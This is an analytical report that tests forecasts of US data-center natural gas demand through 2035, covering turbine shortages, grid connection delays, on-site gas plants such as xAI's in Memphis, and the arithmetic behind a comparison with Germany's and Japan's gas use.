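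Nuclear plants suit data centers well because they run at close to full power for most of the year, but they are slow and expensive to build. The last two reactors completed in the US, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took more than ten years to build and cost over $30 billion for about 2.2 GW. President Trump wants to increase US nuclear capacity from 100 GW to 400 GW by 2050, according to Built In, a technology news site. In the federal data that Taylor and Reolfi use, planned nuclear capacity for 2032 is 2.2 GW, which would generate about 17 TWh a year, or 2% of the electricity demand that data centers are likely to add by 2035.

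### The turbine shortage

Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, have long made most of the world's large gas turbines. GE Vernova's backlog grew from 100 GW to 116 GW in the second quarter of 2026 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*), and the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. The turbine is only part of a power plant, so a plant whose turbine arrives in 2031 might not start operating until 2032 or later.

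By November, GE Vernova had signed contracts for 52 GW that year and expected to have at least 130 GW under contract by year-end, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026) ("GE Vernova's order book reaches $197 billion"). The company also expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025. This suggests that the 2025 quotes of $2,000 to $2,500 are now somewhat low, although the increase will not raise the cost of a whole plant by 50%, because the developer also pays for the steam turbine, cooling equipment, buildings and labor.

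GE Vernova has roughly 100 gas equipment customers in 25 countries, and only a fifth of them are data center operators. American utilities are therefore competing for turbines with foreign utilities as well as technology companies. Rystad Energy says the major manufacturers' order books are full for three years.

Turbine manufacturers are expanding. If 116 GW of orders fill GE Vernova's factories from mid-2026 until 2031, the company must be planning to ship about 25 GW a year. ServerNews reports that Mitsubishi Heavy Industries is upgrading turbine production to meet AI data center demand, and that South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy in US gas turbine orders. New suppliers could shorten the wait for turbines well before 2035.

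The turbine shortage has a limited effect on BNEF's forecast because a utility that can't get a new turbine can run its existing plants harder or postpone closing them. Older plants burn more gas per kilowatt-hour, so a shortage of efficient new ones could increase gas use for the same amount of electricity. The shortage would reduce gas use mainly if it left the grid without enough capacity at peak times, so that data centers opened late or not at all.

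### Gas plants planned for the grid

At the start of 2025, the EIA expected developers to build 23 GW of new gas plants between 2026 and 2030. It now expects 66 GW, according to *Trump and AI spark a natural gas boom* (Storrow, 2026). BNEF's figure for the period to 2030 is nearly the same. Global Energy Monitor's counts are much larger because they include projects at every stage of development.

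| Source | What it covers | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| EIA, in Storrow | New gas plants forecast for 2026–2030 | 66 GW |
| BNEF, in Kaufman and colleagues | New gas plants possible through 2030 | 67.8 GW |
| BNEF, in Kaufman and colleagues | Gas plants due to close through 2030 | 14.3 GW |
| Global Energy Monitor, in International Business Times UK | Under construction | Nearly 30 GW |
| Global Energy Monitor, in International Business Times UK | Pre-construction | 159 GW |
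| Global Energy Monitor, in International Business Times UK | All projects in development | Almost 252 GW |

Subtracting the two stages from Global Energy Monitor's total leaves about 63 GW of projects, presumably at an even earlier stage. More than 97 GW of the total, including some on-site gas, is for data centers, up from about 4 GW in early 2024.

To reach 66 or 68 GW by 2030, developers would have to finish every project under construction and roughly a quarter of the pre-construction projects. That seems achievable for developers who already have turbines on order. But two-thirds of the projects Global Energy Monitor tracks have no confirmed turbine manufacturer, and a developer who orders now will probably miss 2030.

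Few projects that reach the EIA's own list are canceled. Developers had 51.6 GW of fossil-fuel plants on it at the start of 2025 and canceled 1.5 GW, or 2.9%, during the year, according to Taylor and Reolfi. Developers canceled a larger share of planned clean power, 4.7%. About half of the planned fossil capacity is in Texas, Louisiana and Pennsylvania, but Charles River Associates' *Grid under pressure* (2026) finds that the queue of combined-cycle gas projects has grown in every major power region.

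Grid rules add to the demand for gas plants. Some US regions let a data center connect sooner if its owner pays for new generation elsewhere on the grid, an arrangement called "bring your own generation". BloombergNEF points out that many of these regions set no environmental conditions, so the owner can invest in gas. Ireland has a similar rule but makes developers match 80% of their annual demand with additional renewable energy.

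BNEF expects gas use by all US power plants to grow by 18 bcf/d by 2035, enough to generate about 900 TWh. Its figures for plant additions and closures give a net gain of 53.5 GW of gas capacity by 2030. If developers kept up that pace until 2035, the gain would be 107 GW, and at 60% utilization those plants would generate about 560 TWh. Existing plants would have to supply the other 340 TWh by raising their utilization from 37% to about 44%. Neither that pace of construction nor that utilization rate looks impossible, so construction limits alone are not a good reason to dismiss the gas forecast.

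### Record clean power and a 69% gas share

BloombergNEF (BNEF) has itself published some of the best evidence against a high gas share. *US Clean Power Rises With Data Centers* (2026), published in November, says that data center demand and tax credits are driving clean power additions to record levels, while gas competes for the same new demand. According to Kaufman and colleagues, the underlying forecast is that the US will add 89 GW of clean power in 2026 and more in 2027. BNEF also raised its forecast for new onshore wind through 2036 by 15%, to 99.7 GW, partly because of data centers. Hall Welborn, who co-wrote the forecast, still considers data centers good for renewable energy overall, but called the benefit "tainted by the growing gas pipeline".

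Batteries are doing especially well. BNEF raised its forecast for US energy storage by 30% in October, after hyperscalers began placing firm orders (Martucci, 2026, *BNEF ups US energy storage deployment forecast by 30%*). By December, eleven states had passed their annual records for new storage (Martucci, 2026, *SEIA ups 5-year US energy storage forecast amid industry tailwinds*). Batteries charged with midday solar power can replace gas in the evening and reduce the number of new gas plants a utility needs for peak hours.

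Renewables developers say that data center buyers are slowly returning to them after a period of preferring gas (Allsup, 2026, *Building clean power for data centers in a gas-obsessed market*). They have an interest in saying so, but the storage orders are consistent with their claim. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues in *Data Center Power Play* (2026) that clean energy could meet the growth in demand if governments adopted policies to decarbonize the power sector. BNEF, by contrast, is forecasting what the US will do.

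To compare the record additions with the gas forecast, they need to be converted into electricity. In 2024, about a third of the planned solar and battery capacity was batteries, which generate no electricity. If the same is true of the 89 GW, about 59 GW is wind and solar, which would generate 140 TWh a year at an average of 27% of capacity. The American Clean Power Association, a trade group, expected only 60 GW of additions in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *US Clean Power Growth to Hit Record This Year Despite Trump* (2026). That would give about 95 TWh on the same assumptions. (BNEF may be counting more broadly, for example by including rooftop solar.) On either estimate, wind and solar farms built in 2026 and 2027 would together generate at least 190 TWh a year, and perhaps 280.

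If gas supplies 69% of the 800 TWh that data centers add, other sources need to supply only about 250 TWh, and two or three record years of wind and solar construction would be enough. Developers would have built many of those wind and solar farms even without data centers, to use tax credits before they expired or to replace old plants. A forecast of what data centers add would leave those farms out, so a 69% share for gas is consistent with record wind and solar construction.

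The figures for the whole country are harder to reconcile. If total US electricity use grows by about 1,060 TWh by 2035 and gas supplies 900 TWh of the growth, all other sources together can grow by only about 160 TWh. BNEF's forecast for onshore wind alone would add around 300 TWh, before counting any solar. Another source therefore has to shrink, most likely coal. Owners could keep their coal plants open for emergencies but run them much less. If they keep running them as much as they do now, either the gas forecast is too high or Americans will use more electricity than these figures imply.

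The result is sensitive to rounding. If data centers use 19% of US electricity in 2035 instead of 20%, total use is about 280 TWh higher, and other sources could grow by about 440 TWh. Even that increase would cover only BNEF's wind forecast and about two more years of solar construction at the 2026 pace. BNEF's gas forecast therefore seems to depend on a sharp slowdown in solar construction after the tax credits expire, a large fall in coal generation, or some of both.

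Existing construction plans suggest a more even split between gas and renewables. Taylor and Reolfi count about 285 GW of power projects of all kinds planned or under construction, nearly all due by 2031, and estimate that the planned gas plants would generate about as much electricity as the planned solar and wind farms. Rystad Energy expects US renewables to meet much of the energy demand while gas plants mainly provide reliability. Gas plants used that way would run fewer hours and burn less fuel than BNEF expects, even if developers built just as many.

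## Gas plants built beside data centers

Unlike utilities, data center developers have no existing power plants to use while they wait for a grid connection, so many plan to build their own. Gas accounts for more than 80% of the generating capacity they have proposed, according to *The marathon* (2026), a study by the research arm of the Dutch bank Rabobank.

### The wait for a connection

A developer can build a data center in 12 to 24 months, but Rabobank finds that a grid connection can take seven years or more. Before connecting a customer this large, engineers have to study whether existing lines and transformers can carry the load and what else the grid would need. Speculative requests slow these studies. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) reports that AEP Ohio had 35 GW of requests in mid-2024, 68% of them from developers who did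 not yet control the land.

Connection dates also slip. Some utilities promised developers several hundred megawatts in 2027 and later told them to wait until 2029 or beyond, according to 李's *SemiAnalysis：美国电网容量2027年或转负，AI数据中心被迫走向"自备电源"时代* ("US grid capacity may turn negative in 2027, forcing AI data centers to supply their own power"). Fortune notes that a developer can build an on-site plant without approval from a utility or grid operator. The plant still needs an air pollution permit, which can take a year or more even in Texas.

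Waiting for a grid connection costs a data center far more than the electricity does. Pandey and colleagues estimate that an AI data center earns $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. Rabobank puts power from gas engines at $107 per megawatt-hour (MWh), or 10.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, over their first five years, against about $86 per MWh for the average industrial customer on the grid. For a gigawatt running all year, the difference is about $184 million, which the data center would earn within a week. Modo Energy, a research firm, assumes that power from engines costs more, at $125 per MWh, but this is still only about 13% of computing revenue.

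### The 48 GW requirement

BNEF forecasts 147 GW of growth. If the grid connects 10 GW of data centers a year for ten years, the shortfall would be roughly equal to BNEF's figure of 48 GW. About 21 GW of that shortfall would exist by 2030.

The amount of on-site gas power needed is the difference between two much larger numbers, the demand from new data centers and the capacity the grid can connect, so it is very sensitive to both. If the grid connected 8 GW a year, developers would need 67 GW of on-site gas, and at 12 GW a year they would need 27 GW. If they built 10% fewer new data centers than BNEF expects, the amount needed would fall by almost a third.

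Ten gigawatts a year is a record, so repeating it for a decade would be an achievement. Regulators are trying to exceed that rate. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission told six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large customers, according to Rabobank. BloombergNEF considers most policies for speeding up connections too new to evaluate.

Faster paperwork would not create more power plants. 李 cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the US is adding only about 15 GW of capacity a year that the grid can rely on at peak times, rising to more than 20 GW around the end of the decade. Data centers must share this capacity with factories and homes. On these figures, the grid could connect somewhat more than 10 GW of data centers a year, but probably not twice as much.

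SemiAnalysis expects a much larger market for on-site power than BNEF does. It forecasts that data centers will buy more than 50 GW of on-site power equipment a year by 2029. One year's sales would then exceed what BNEF thinks developers need over ten years, and would be more than three times BNEF's forecast for yearly growth in data center capacity. Spare units and early orders could explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it.

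### Choosing the equipment

The table compares the main types of equipment. Heat rates are typical values, and fuel costs assume gas at $3.50 per million Btu, the price in Rabobank's model. Delivery times are from Pandey and colleagues, except those for large turbines and fuel cells, which are from Rabobank's *The sprint*.

| Equipment | Size of one unit | Heat rate, Btu per kWh | Fuel cost per MWh | Delivery time | Average total cost per MWh (Rabobank) |
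|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large turbines, combined-cycle | Hundreds of MW | about 6,500 | $23 | 3 to 7 years | $101 over 5 years, $55 over 15 |
| Aeroderivative turbines | 30 to 60 MW | about 9,200 | $32 | 18 to 36 months | $106 over 5 years, never below $74 to $84 |
| Piston engines | 3 to 20 MW | about 8,500 | $30 | 15 to 24 months | $107 over 5 years, never below $74 to $84 |
| Fuel cells | Under 1 MW | about 7,000 | $25 | From 90 days | Not given |

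A large combined-cycle plant is a poor choice for a developer in a hurry because turbines are in short supply and the plant takes about two years to build after the turbine arrives.

An aeroderivative turbine is a jet engine adapted to drive a generator. It reaches full power in five to ten minutes, and a crew can usually install one in two to four weeks. It wastes more heat than a combined-cycle plant because it has no steam stage, and it becomes less efficient at part load. Small industrial turbines, which are designed for use on the ground, cost slightly less but start more slowly, and refurbished ones can arrive in under a year.

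Power equipment manufacturers have long backlogs, so developers are looking for unusual suppliers. *Bypassing the Grid*, a survey by the market intelligence firm Cleanview, describes a $1.25 billion order with Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold power generation equipment. Pandey and colleagues report that the data center developer Crusoe placed the order, which was for 1.2 GW.

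Piston engines work like the engine in a car, but a large one can be more than 14 metres long. They tolerate heat and dust better than many turbines, and stay more efficient when running at 50% to 80% of full power. A good engine usually burns less gas than a small turbine without a steam stage for the same output. Jenny Martos of Global Energy Monitor told Grist that engines are less efficient than gas turbines, which is true of turbines in combined-cycle plants. Engines also need a lot of maintenance. Pandey and colleagues calculate that a 2 GW plant might have 500 of them and need more than 2,000 minor services a year.

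A fuel cell produces electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. The type sold to data centers, mainly by Bloom Energy, uses a hot ceramic layer. Fuel cells are efficient and quick to install, and they cause little local air pollution. They generally cost more than turbines unless the developer counts the value of opening the data center early, and the cells wear out and need replacing every few years.

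Developers often use whatever generating equipment they can get. Meta's plant in Ohio combines five different types of turbines and engines. Rabobank finds that developers have specified the equipment for about 40 GW of planned on-site gas capacity. Aeroderivative and other small turbines make up 36% of that, engines 26% and combined-cycle plants another 26%.

### Spare units

The US grid supplies power 99.93% of the time on average, according to Pandey and colleagues, which leaves about six hours a year without it. Data centers traditionally aim for 99.999%, or about five minutes a year without power, and use batteries and diesel generators to make up the difference. A data center with no grid connection needs spare generators just to match the grid's reliability.

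Plants with smaller generators need less spare capacity. Suppose a data center draws a constant 400 MW, and each generator is out of service 5% of the time, at random. A single 400 MW turbine would need two spares to match the grid's 99.93% reliability, for a total of three times the capacity the data center uses. Eight 50 MW turbines would need four spares, or 50% extra. Forty 10 MW engines would need eight, or 20% extra. Real operators can manage with fewer spares because they schedule maintenance and have other backup.

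The 48 GW requirement seems to be based on one gigawatt of gas plant for each gigawatt of data center. With 20% to 50% spare capacity, developers would have to install 58 to 72 GW. They may need less, since data centers rarely draw their full capacity. 李 adds that some AI companies now accept lower reliability in exchange for an earlier start. Spare units add little to gas use because they are mostly idle, so an on-site plant will burn less gas than its capacity suggests.

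Batteries can cover short gaps and smooth the sudden swings in power use that AI training causes. Fluence Energy, a storage company, is discussing batteries that would help data centers start before their turbines arrive, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Are Finding a Surprising Way to Deploy Batteries*.

### What on-site power costs over time

BNEF's client note "Data Center On-Site Gas Power Costs: Engines Beat Turbines" compares these technologies. Musfika Mishi, the analyst behind it, discusses it on BNEF's podcast, but the public page gives only the ranking in the title and no prices.

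Rabobank estimates that power from engines and power from aeroderivative turbines cost almost the same. Its model divides everything the owner has spent since construction began by all the electricity produced so far. This average starts high because the construction cost is spread over only a few years of output. For engines and aeroderivative turbines, it falls to the $80s by year nine, then jumps to about $100 around year ten, when the owner has to rebuild the fleet. Combined-cycle plants don't need that rebuild, so their average cost keeps falling.

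Power from a combined-cycle plant that runs for 15 years is estimated to cost $55 per MWh, compared with $86 from the grid. *Beyond the Grid* (Curcio, 2026) gives a lower cost for generation, $47, but estimates that a complete supply for the site costs about $114, compared with $92 from the grid. The $114 includes standby charges, which a customer pays to keep the grid available as backup. Whether the plant is cheaper than the grid therefore depends on whether the data center can do without that backup, a risk few owners would take.

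### How much developers have announced

BNEF's published totals for 2026 do not all cover the same area.

| Date in 2026 | Area | Announced or planned | Operating or under construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | World | 114 GW | 2 GW operating, about 7.5 GW under construction |
| July | Probably US | 124 GW | "Only a small share" under construction |
| August | US | 126 GW | Not given |
| November | World | 181 GW | Not given |
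| November | US | 165 GW | Not given |

Bloomberg Government reported that 7.5 GW was under construction in March, but did not make clear whether that figure covers the world, the US or only Texas. Almost 90% of the planned projects were in the US. If those were of average size, they would total about 100 GW.

The worldwide total grew by 59% in eight months, from 114 GW in March to 181 GW in November, and US plans probably grew by a similar proportion. Comparing the March total with the November figure of 165 GW understates the growth, because the latter covers only the US. The July figure is probably also for the US, since it appears in BloombergNEF's US data center outlook and is close to the August count. The August count covered 99 plants, which could emit 318 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, according to Business Report's *Data centers need power now. Natural gas is filling the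 gap*.

Other organizations get very different totals. Global Energy Monitor counted 189 GW of on-site gas planned at US data centers by mid-2026, according to Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming* (2026). That is half of the 378 GW that Martos's *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* gives for US gas plants of all kinds. Cleanview's surveys include on-site power other than gas, yet it counted only 97 GW in August, according to Gulf News' *AI data centers drive off-grid gas boom, rivaling Mexico’s power capacity*. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Data Centers Turning to Off-Grid Gas Plants* (2026) gives more than 115 GW for October and says only a small fraction is operating or under construction.

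The number of these projects likely to be finished is a better test of the 48 GW requirement. In July, BNEF found target opening dates for 56% of the announced capacity, or about 69 GW. Developers would have to complete 70% of that by 2035 to reach 48 GW. Human Progress cites an estimate by Cleanview's founder, Michael Thomas, that only about 30% of proposed US gas plants have historically begun operating. At that rate, BNEF's full July list would yield 37 GW, and the US list in November would yield 50 GW.

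The November list is therefore just long enough, if on-site plants succeed as often as gas plants usually do. They might succeed more often because they avoid the grid queue, or less often because many data center developers are new to the business and, Latitude Media reports, most of the on-site projects have not disclosed an equipment supplier.

Krawczyk is more pessimistic in *Data center demand is soaring, and off-grid gas won’t fix the problem* and expects on-site gas to leave a large power shortfall. BNEF itself doubts that the credible projects developers have announced would be enough for its AI chip scenario unless the grid connects data centers much faster. BNEF's base forecast needs much less on-site gas.

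### Abilene and Memphis

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, serves OpenAI and Oracle. Crusoe designed it for about 1.2 GW and planned a gas plant of about 360 MW beside it. In early 2025, Crusoe sought an air permit for the plant from the Texas environmental regulator. The plant could supply less than a third of the power the campus needs at full load, and Pandey and colleagues list Abilene among the AI sites that run on the grid. Counting the whole campus as on-site gas demand would therefore overstate that demand.

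xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, relied on gas much more heavily in Memphis, Tennessee. It built its first Colossus data center in four months in 2024 and powered it with truck-mounted turbines and engines. The turbines could produce 16 MW each, and xAI rented them to avoid the wait for new ones. By the end of 2025, it had more than 500 MW of turbines near its data centers.

Some of those turbines had no permits. Food & Water Watch, a campaign group, counts 35 of these, which could reportedly emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. These gases irritate the lungs and help form smog. In July 2025 the county health department permitted 15 turbines totaling about 247 MW. Pandey and colleagues say that Tennessee could not approve a larger plant in time, so xAI built one across the state line in Mississippi. Legal disputes over the Memphis turbines continued in November 2026, according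 to Newsroom America.

Colossus 2, xAI's second data center in the area, was the only off-grid data center completed by July 2026, according to Latitude Media. It uses batteries as well as gas turbines. BNEF also found that Abilene and the first Colossus had performance problems after they switched on, and warned that some capacity may take longer to reach full output. Tim Hade of the energy company Voltus told Latitude Media's podcast that too few people have the electrical skills to build such large private power systems.

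### After the grid connection arrives

BNEF expects most data centers to have a grid connection eventually. Pandey and colleagues describe xAI's strategy as running on local generation first, then keeping the equipment as backup once grid power arrives. Rabobank believes most planned on-site gas is for this kind of temporary use, and finds that some suppliers include termination clauses in their contracts.

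Whether a data center switches to grid power depends partly on whether it rents or owns its gas engines. One that rents can stop paying for them when the grid arrives, so it has a reason to switch from gas power at about $107 per MWh to grid power at $86. One that bought its engines has already paid for construction. Turning them off would save only fuel and maintenance, perhaps $40 to $45 per MWh, and grid power would cost about twice that, so it has a reason to keep running them. BNEF's November report warns of this risk, which Mishi calls "fossil fuel lock-in".

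Grid customers often pay fixed charges however much power they use, so a data center that connects to the grid has less reason to keep running its gas engines. It has even less reason around year ten, when the owner has to pay for a rebuild. But a plant that opens in 2027 won't reach that point until 2037, so many of the on-site plants that developers own could still be running in 2035, even if the data centers switch to the grid later.

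A data center that uses an average of 1 GW burns about 0.20 bcf/d of gas if it runs on piston engines. If it moves to the grid, and gas plants there supply 69% of its power at 7,500 Btu per kWh, its gas use falls by 40%, to about 0.12 bcf/d. The engines then serve as backup and burn very little gas. If the owner keeps running the engines instead, gas use stays at 0.20 bcf/d. An on-site combined-cycle plant would burn about 0.15 bcf/d.

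While grid connections are scarce, these savings at one data center are offset by gas use at another. If the grid can connect only 10 GW of data centers a year, as BNEF assumes, a data center that switches from its own engines to the grid takes a connection that another could have used. The other then has to run on gas, possibly with the same rented turbines. About 48 GW of data centers would depend on on-site power in 2035, regardless of which ones had switched. National gas use would fall only if the grid connected data centers faster.

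Some developers plan to use on-site gas permanently. Rhodium Group's *Assessing Data Center Power Options with the Transition Acceleration Framework* (2026) assumes that these plants will be combined-cycle, a type that makes up about a quarter of the equipment developers have specified. SemiAnalysis describes hybrid sites emerging in Texas that generate some of their own power and take the rest from the grid.

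The largest permanent projects include their own gas pipelines. In Wyoming, Crusoe's Project Jade will have a dedicated supply of 419 million cubic feet a day for a 1.8 GW campus that could grow to 10 GW. A pipeline in New Mexico will deliver another 400 million to a planned 4 GW campus that will also use renewable power. At full flow, the two sites would burn about 0.8 billion cubic feet a day, roughly a quarter of the 2.9 to 3.4 billion that Oil & Gas Watch reported for all new on-site plants.

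## Checking the arithmetic and the comparison with Germany and Japan

A power plant that produces one gigawatt for a whole day generates 24 million kilowatt-hours. Multiplying this by the plant's heat rate gives the fuel energy it needs, in Btu. A billion cubic feet of typical US gas contains about 1.037 trillion Btu, so the conversion is:

gas in bcf/d = average output in GW × 24 million × heat rate ÷ 1.037 trillion

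At a heat rate of 7,000 Btu per kWh, which is typical of a good combined-cycle plant, generating one gigawatt takes 168 billion Btu of gas a day, or 0.16 bcf/d. At 10,000 Btu per kWh, which is closer to an old simple-cycle plant, it takes 0.23 bcf/d.

Burning 15 bcf/d of gas would generate about 93 GW around the clock in efficient plants, or 65 GW in inefficient ones. At 60% utilization, about 154 GW of data centers would use all of that 93 GW. BNEF expects the US to add only 147 GW of data centers by 2035, and expects gas to supply 69% of the energy for the grid-connected ones. The published inputs therefore seem too small to produce the published result.

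### Rebuilding the 15

The 147 GW of new data centers would use 88 GW on average at 60% utilization. If gas supplies 69% of that, gas plants would produce 61 GW. At 7,000 Btu per kWh, they would burn 9.9 bcf/d, about two-thirds of BNEF's figure.

The result changes little with different starting figures. Using BNEF's forecast of a 120 GW average draw in 2035, about 92 GW more than now, gives 10.3 bcf/d instead of 9.9. Starting from the 40 GW of existing capacity in BNEF's December forecast, rather than 47 GW, would add about 0.5 bcf/d to the 9.9, and starting from the 64 GW in S&P Global's broader count would subtract 1.2 bcf/d.

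Utilization and heat rate matter more. The table gives the growth in gas use, in bcf/d, for 147 GW of new data centers and a gas share of 69%.

| Utilization of new data centers | 7,000 Btu per kWh | 8,000 Btu per kWh | 9,000 Btu per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.7 |
| 70% | 11.5 | 13.1 | 14.8 |
| 80% | 13.1 | 15.0 | 16.9 |
| 90% | 14.8 | 16.9 | 19.0 |

Reaching 15 bcf/d requires a combination such as 80% utilization and 8,000 Btu per kWh. The gas share also has a large effect. At 60% utilization and 7,000 Btu per kWh, each additional ten percentage points of gas share adds 1.4 bcf/d.

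*Adapting natural gas infrastructure to meet AI's energy demand*, by the consultancy PwC, estimates that AI will add 7.58 bcf/d of gas demand by 2035 in its bear case, 8.55 in its base case and 11.47 in its bull case. A result of about 10 is within that range, while BNEF's 15 is almost a third above the top. However, PwC counts only demand from AI, while BNEF counts demand from all data centers.

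### What could close the gap

Higher utilization is the obvious candidate, but BNEF doesn't appear to assume enough of it to produce 15 bcf/d by itself. That would take 91% utilization, and an average draw of 120 GW from 194 GW of capacity is only 62%. Utilization is a candidate because BNEF has raised its forecast of AI's share of capacity. In December, it expected that share to rise from about 12% to almost 40% by 2035, according to Energy Connects, and its July figure was higher.

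Less efficient power plants could explain only part of the gap. Explaining all of it at 60% utilization would require an average heat rate of about 10,650 Btu per kWh, the level expected if old simple-cycle turbines supplied nearly all the new demand. An average of 8,000 is much more plausible, particularly if the turbine shortage forces utilities to run older plants more.

Power lines also lose roughly 5% of the electricity they carry, so plants have to generate more than data centers use. That adds about 0.5 bcf/d.

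The 69% could instead cover every grid-connected data center in 2035, including existing ones. Gas would then supply 83 GW of the 120 GW average, compared with about 11 GW of today's 28 GW. That 72 GW increase would require 11.6 bcf/d of gas at 7,000 Btu per kWh. At 8,000 Btu per kWh and with the line losses included, it would require 13.9 bcf/d, which is close enough to 15 given the forecast's wide margin of error.

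That calculation treats all data centers as grid-connected. If developers build 48 GW of on-site gas for data centers that the grid can't connect, only 99 GW of the new capacity would be on the grid. At 60% utilization, a 69% gas share and 7,000 Btu per kWh, those grid-connected data centers would add 6.6 bcf/d. With the more generous assumptions of the previous paragraph, they would add about 10 bcf/d. Oil & Gas Watch attributes 15 bcf/d to grid-connected data centers alone, which is hard to reconcile with either figure.

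The numbers fit better if the 15 bcf/d already includes on-site gas. On-site plants would burn 6.9 bcf/d and grid plants 8.2, for a total of 15.1. This assumes that the 48 GW runs entirely on gas at 9,000 Btu per kWh, that the other 99 GW gets 69% of its power from gas at 7,500 Btu per kWh, and that all of it runs at the 69% utilization in BNEF's December forecast. Other assumptions give other totals, and BNEF may have used a different method, but the close match is evidence against adding another 3 bcf/d for on-site plants.

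An even simpler calculation also gives about 15 bcf/d. If gas plants with a heat rate of 7,000 Btu/kWh supplied all 92 GW of the growth in average demand, they would burn 14.9 bcf/d. The match might be a coincidence, since this calculation doesn't use the 69%.

BNEF's December projection is easier to reproduce. Gülen (2025), in *Data center power demand to triple by 2035*, reports that BNEF expected in December that capacity would grow from 40 GW to 106 GW. At that forecast's utilization rates, average demand would grow by about 50 GW. None of the coverage gives a gas share for December, but a share of 69% and a heat rate of 7,000 Btu/kWh would imply gas use of 5.5 bcf/d. The published 6.9 bcf/d is 25% higher than that estimate, while the published 15 bcf/d is 46% higher than the equivalent estimate of 10.3 bcf/d.

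So BNEF probably changed other assumptions besides the number of data centers between December and September. It may have assumed less efficient plants or a higher gas share, or started counting on-site gas.

### The on-site figure

For on-site gas, by contrast, the calculation gives a higher figure than the reported one. If 48 GW of plants ran at 60% of capacity with a heat rate of 9,000 Btu/kWh, they would burn 6.0 bcf/d, about twice the 2.9 to 3.4 bcf/d that Oil & Gas Watch reports.

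More efficient equipment can't account for the difference. Even if every on-site plant were combined-cycle, with a heat rate of 6,500 Btu per kWh, the total would still be 4.3 bcf/d. At 9,000 Btu per kWh, the reported range implies either that 48 GW of plants run at only 29% to 34% of capacity or that only 23 to 27 GW run at 60%.

Low running hours are plausible if the 48 GW includes spare units, or if many plants become backup once their data centers get a grid connection. The fleet could also plausibly be smaller. If the grid connected 12 GW of data centers a year instead of 10, developers would need 27 GW of on-site gas, which would burn 3.4 bcf/d, the top of the reported range. BNEF's gas analysts may expect the grid to connect data centers faster than it has in the past.

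BNEF's emissions estimates provide a rough check, because burning 1 bcf/d of gas for a year releases about 20 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. In August, BNEF put emissions from 126 GW of on-site plants at 318 million tonnes a year, which is equivalent to burning nearly 16 bcf/d. At the same rate per gigawatt, 48 GW would burn 6.0 bcf/d, the same as in the calculation above.

The November estimate is much lower. BloombergNEF says building and running every announced on-site plant in the US would add emissions equal to 10% of the power sector's 2025 total. That is roughly 150 million tonnes for 165 GW of plants, which corresponds to burning 7.5 bcf/d of gas. At that rate, 48 GW would burn only 2.2 bcf/d. BloombergNEF may have subtracted the emissions from grid plants that would otherwise have supplied the same data centers. If so, actual gas use would be higher and closer to the August estimate.

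It makes little sense to raise the on-site figure to 6 bcf/d and keep the grid figure at 15. With on-site plants burning that much, 48 GW of data centers would be off the grid, which would widen the gap on the grid side. If both figures did hold, the total would be 21 bcf/d, easily more than Germany and Japan combined.

### How much gas Germany and Japan use

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy*, an annual compilation of national energy data, gives the figures for 2025 in billion cubic metres. One billion cubic metres a year is 0.0968 bcf/d.

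| Country | Gas use in 2025, billion cubic metres | Gas use in 2025, bcf/d |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 913.4 | 88.4 |
| Russia | 480.0 | 46.4 |
| China | 441.9 | 42.8 |
| Iran | 256.3 | 24.8 |
| Saudi Arabia | 133.8 | 12.9 |
| Canada | 132.3 | 12.8 |
| Mexico | 99.7 | 9.6 |
| Japan | 90.4 | 8.7 |
| Germany | 78.5 | 7.6 |
| Germany and Japan together | 168.9 | 16.3 |

The energy in a cubic metre of gas varies from place to place, so the Energy Institute adjusts its figures to a standard cubic metre of 40 megajoules. A cubic metre of typical US gas contains about 38.6 megajoules. Supplying Germany and Japan with the same energy from American gas would therefore take slightly more gas, about 16.9 bcf/d.

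National statistics agree closely with these figures. Germany's energy regulator puts the country's consumption at 864 TWh, equivalent to 7.8 bcf/d of US gas (Bundesnetzagentur, *The gas market in 2025*, 2026). Schenke (2025) of BDEW, the German association of energy and water companies, gives a preliminary count of 875 TWh, or 7.9 bcf/d.

Japan imports almost all of its gas as LNG. Its finance ministry counted 64.98 million tonnes in 2025, according to Gas Processing News' *Japan's LNG imports fall 1.4% in 2025 to 64.98 million tons* (2026). The EIA (2026) equates 1.3 million tonnes of LNG with 62 billion cubic feet of gas, which makes Japan's imports about 8.5 bcf/d. Adding the German regulator's figure gives at least 16.3 bcf/d for the two countries, since Japan also produces a little gas.

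BNEF's 15 bcf/d is 8% to 11% less than Germany and Japan use combined, depending on whether the comparison is by volume or by energy. The larger total, which includes on-site gas, is 17.9 to 18.4 bcf/d, or 6% to 13% more than the two countries use. The headline is therefore true only of the larger total, not of the 15 bcf/d that BNEF gives alongside its 69%. If the 15 bcf/d already includes on-site plants, the calculation behind the headline is wrong.

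A better way to reach a similar conclusion is to add the 1.5 to 2 bcf/d that US data centers already account for to the growth of 15 bcf/d. The total for 2035 is 16.5 to 17 bcf/d, about the same as Germany and Japan together use now. Even without a separate on-site figure, it would be fair to say that data centers could burn "as much as Germany and Japan combined", but the totals are too close to say "more than".

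### Fifth in the world

The claim that 15 bcf/d exceeds the gas use of every country except the US, Russia, China and Iran is correct. ServerNews credits the comparison to EIA data, and the Energy Institute's figures give the same result. Saudi Arabia and Canada come next, at about 13 bcf/d each, or a little more after adjusting for energy content. Iran uses almost 25 bcf/d, so 18 bcf/d would rank in the same place as 15.

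This claim depends less on how the figure is defined than the comparison with Germany and Japan does, but it still depends on the forecast. If gas use grew by 10 bcf/d, as in the rough reconstruction, the growth would roughly equal Mexico's consumption and be well below Saudi Arabia's or Canada's.

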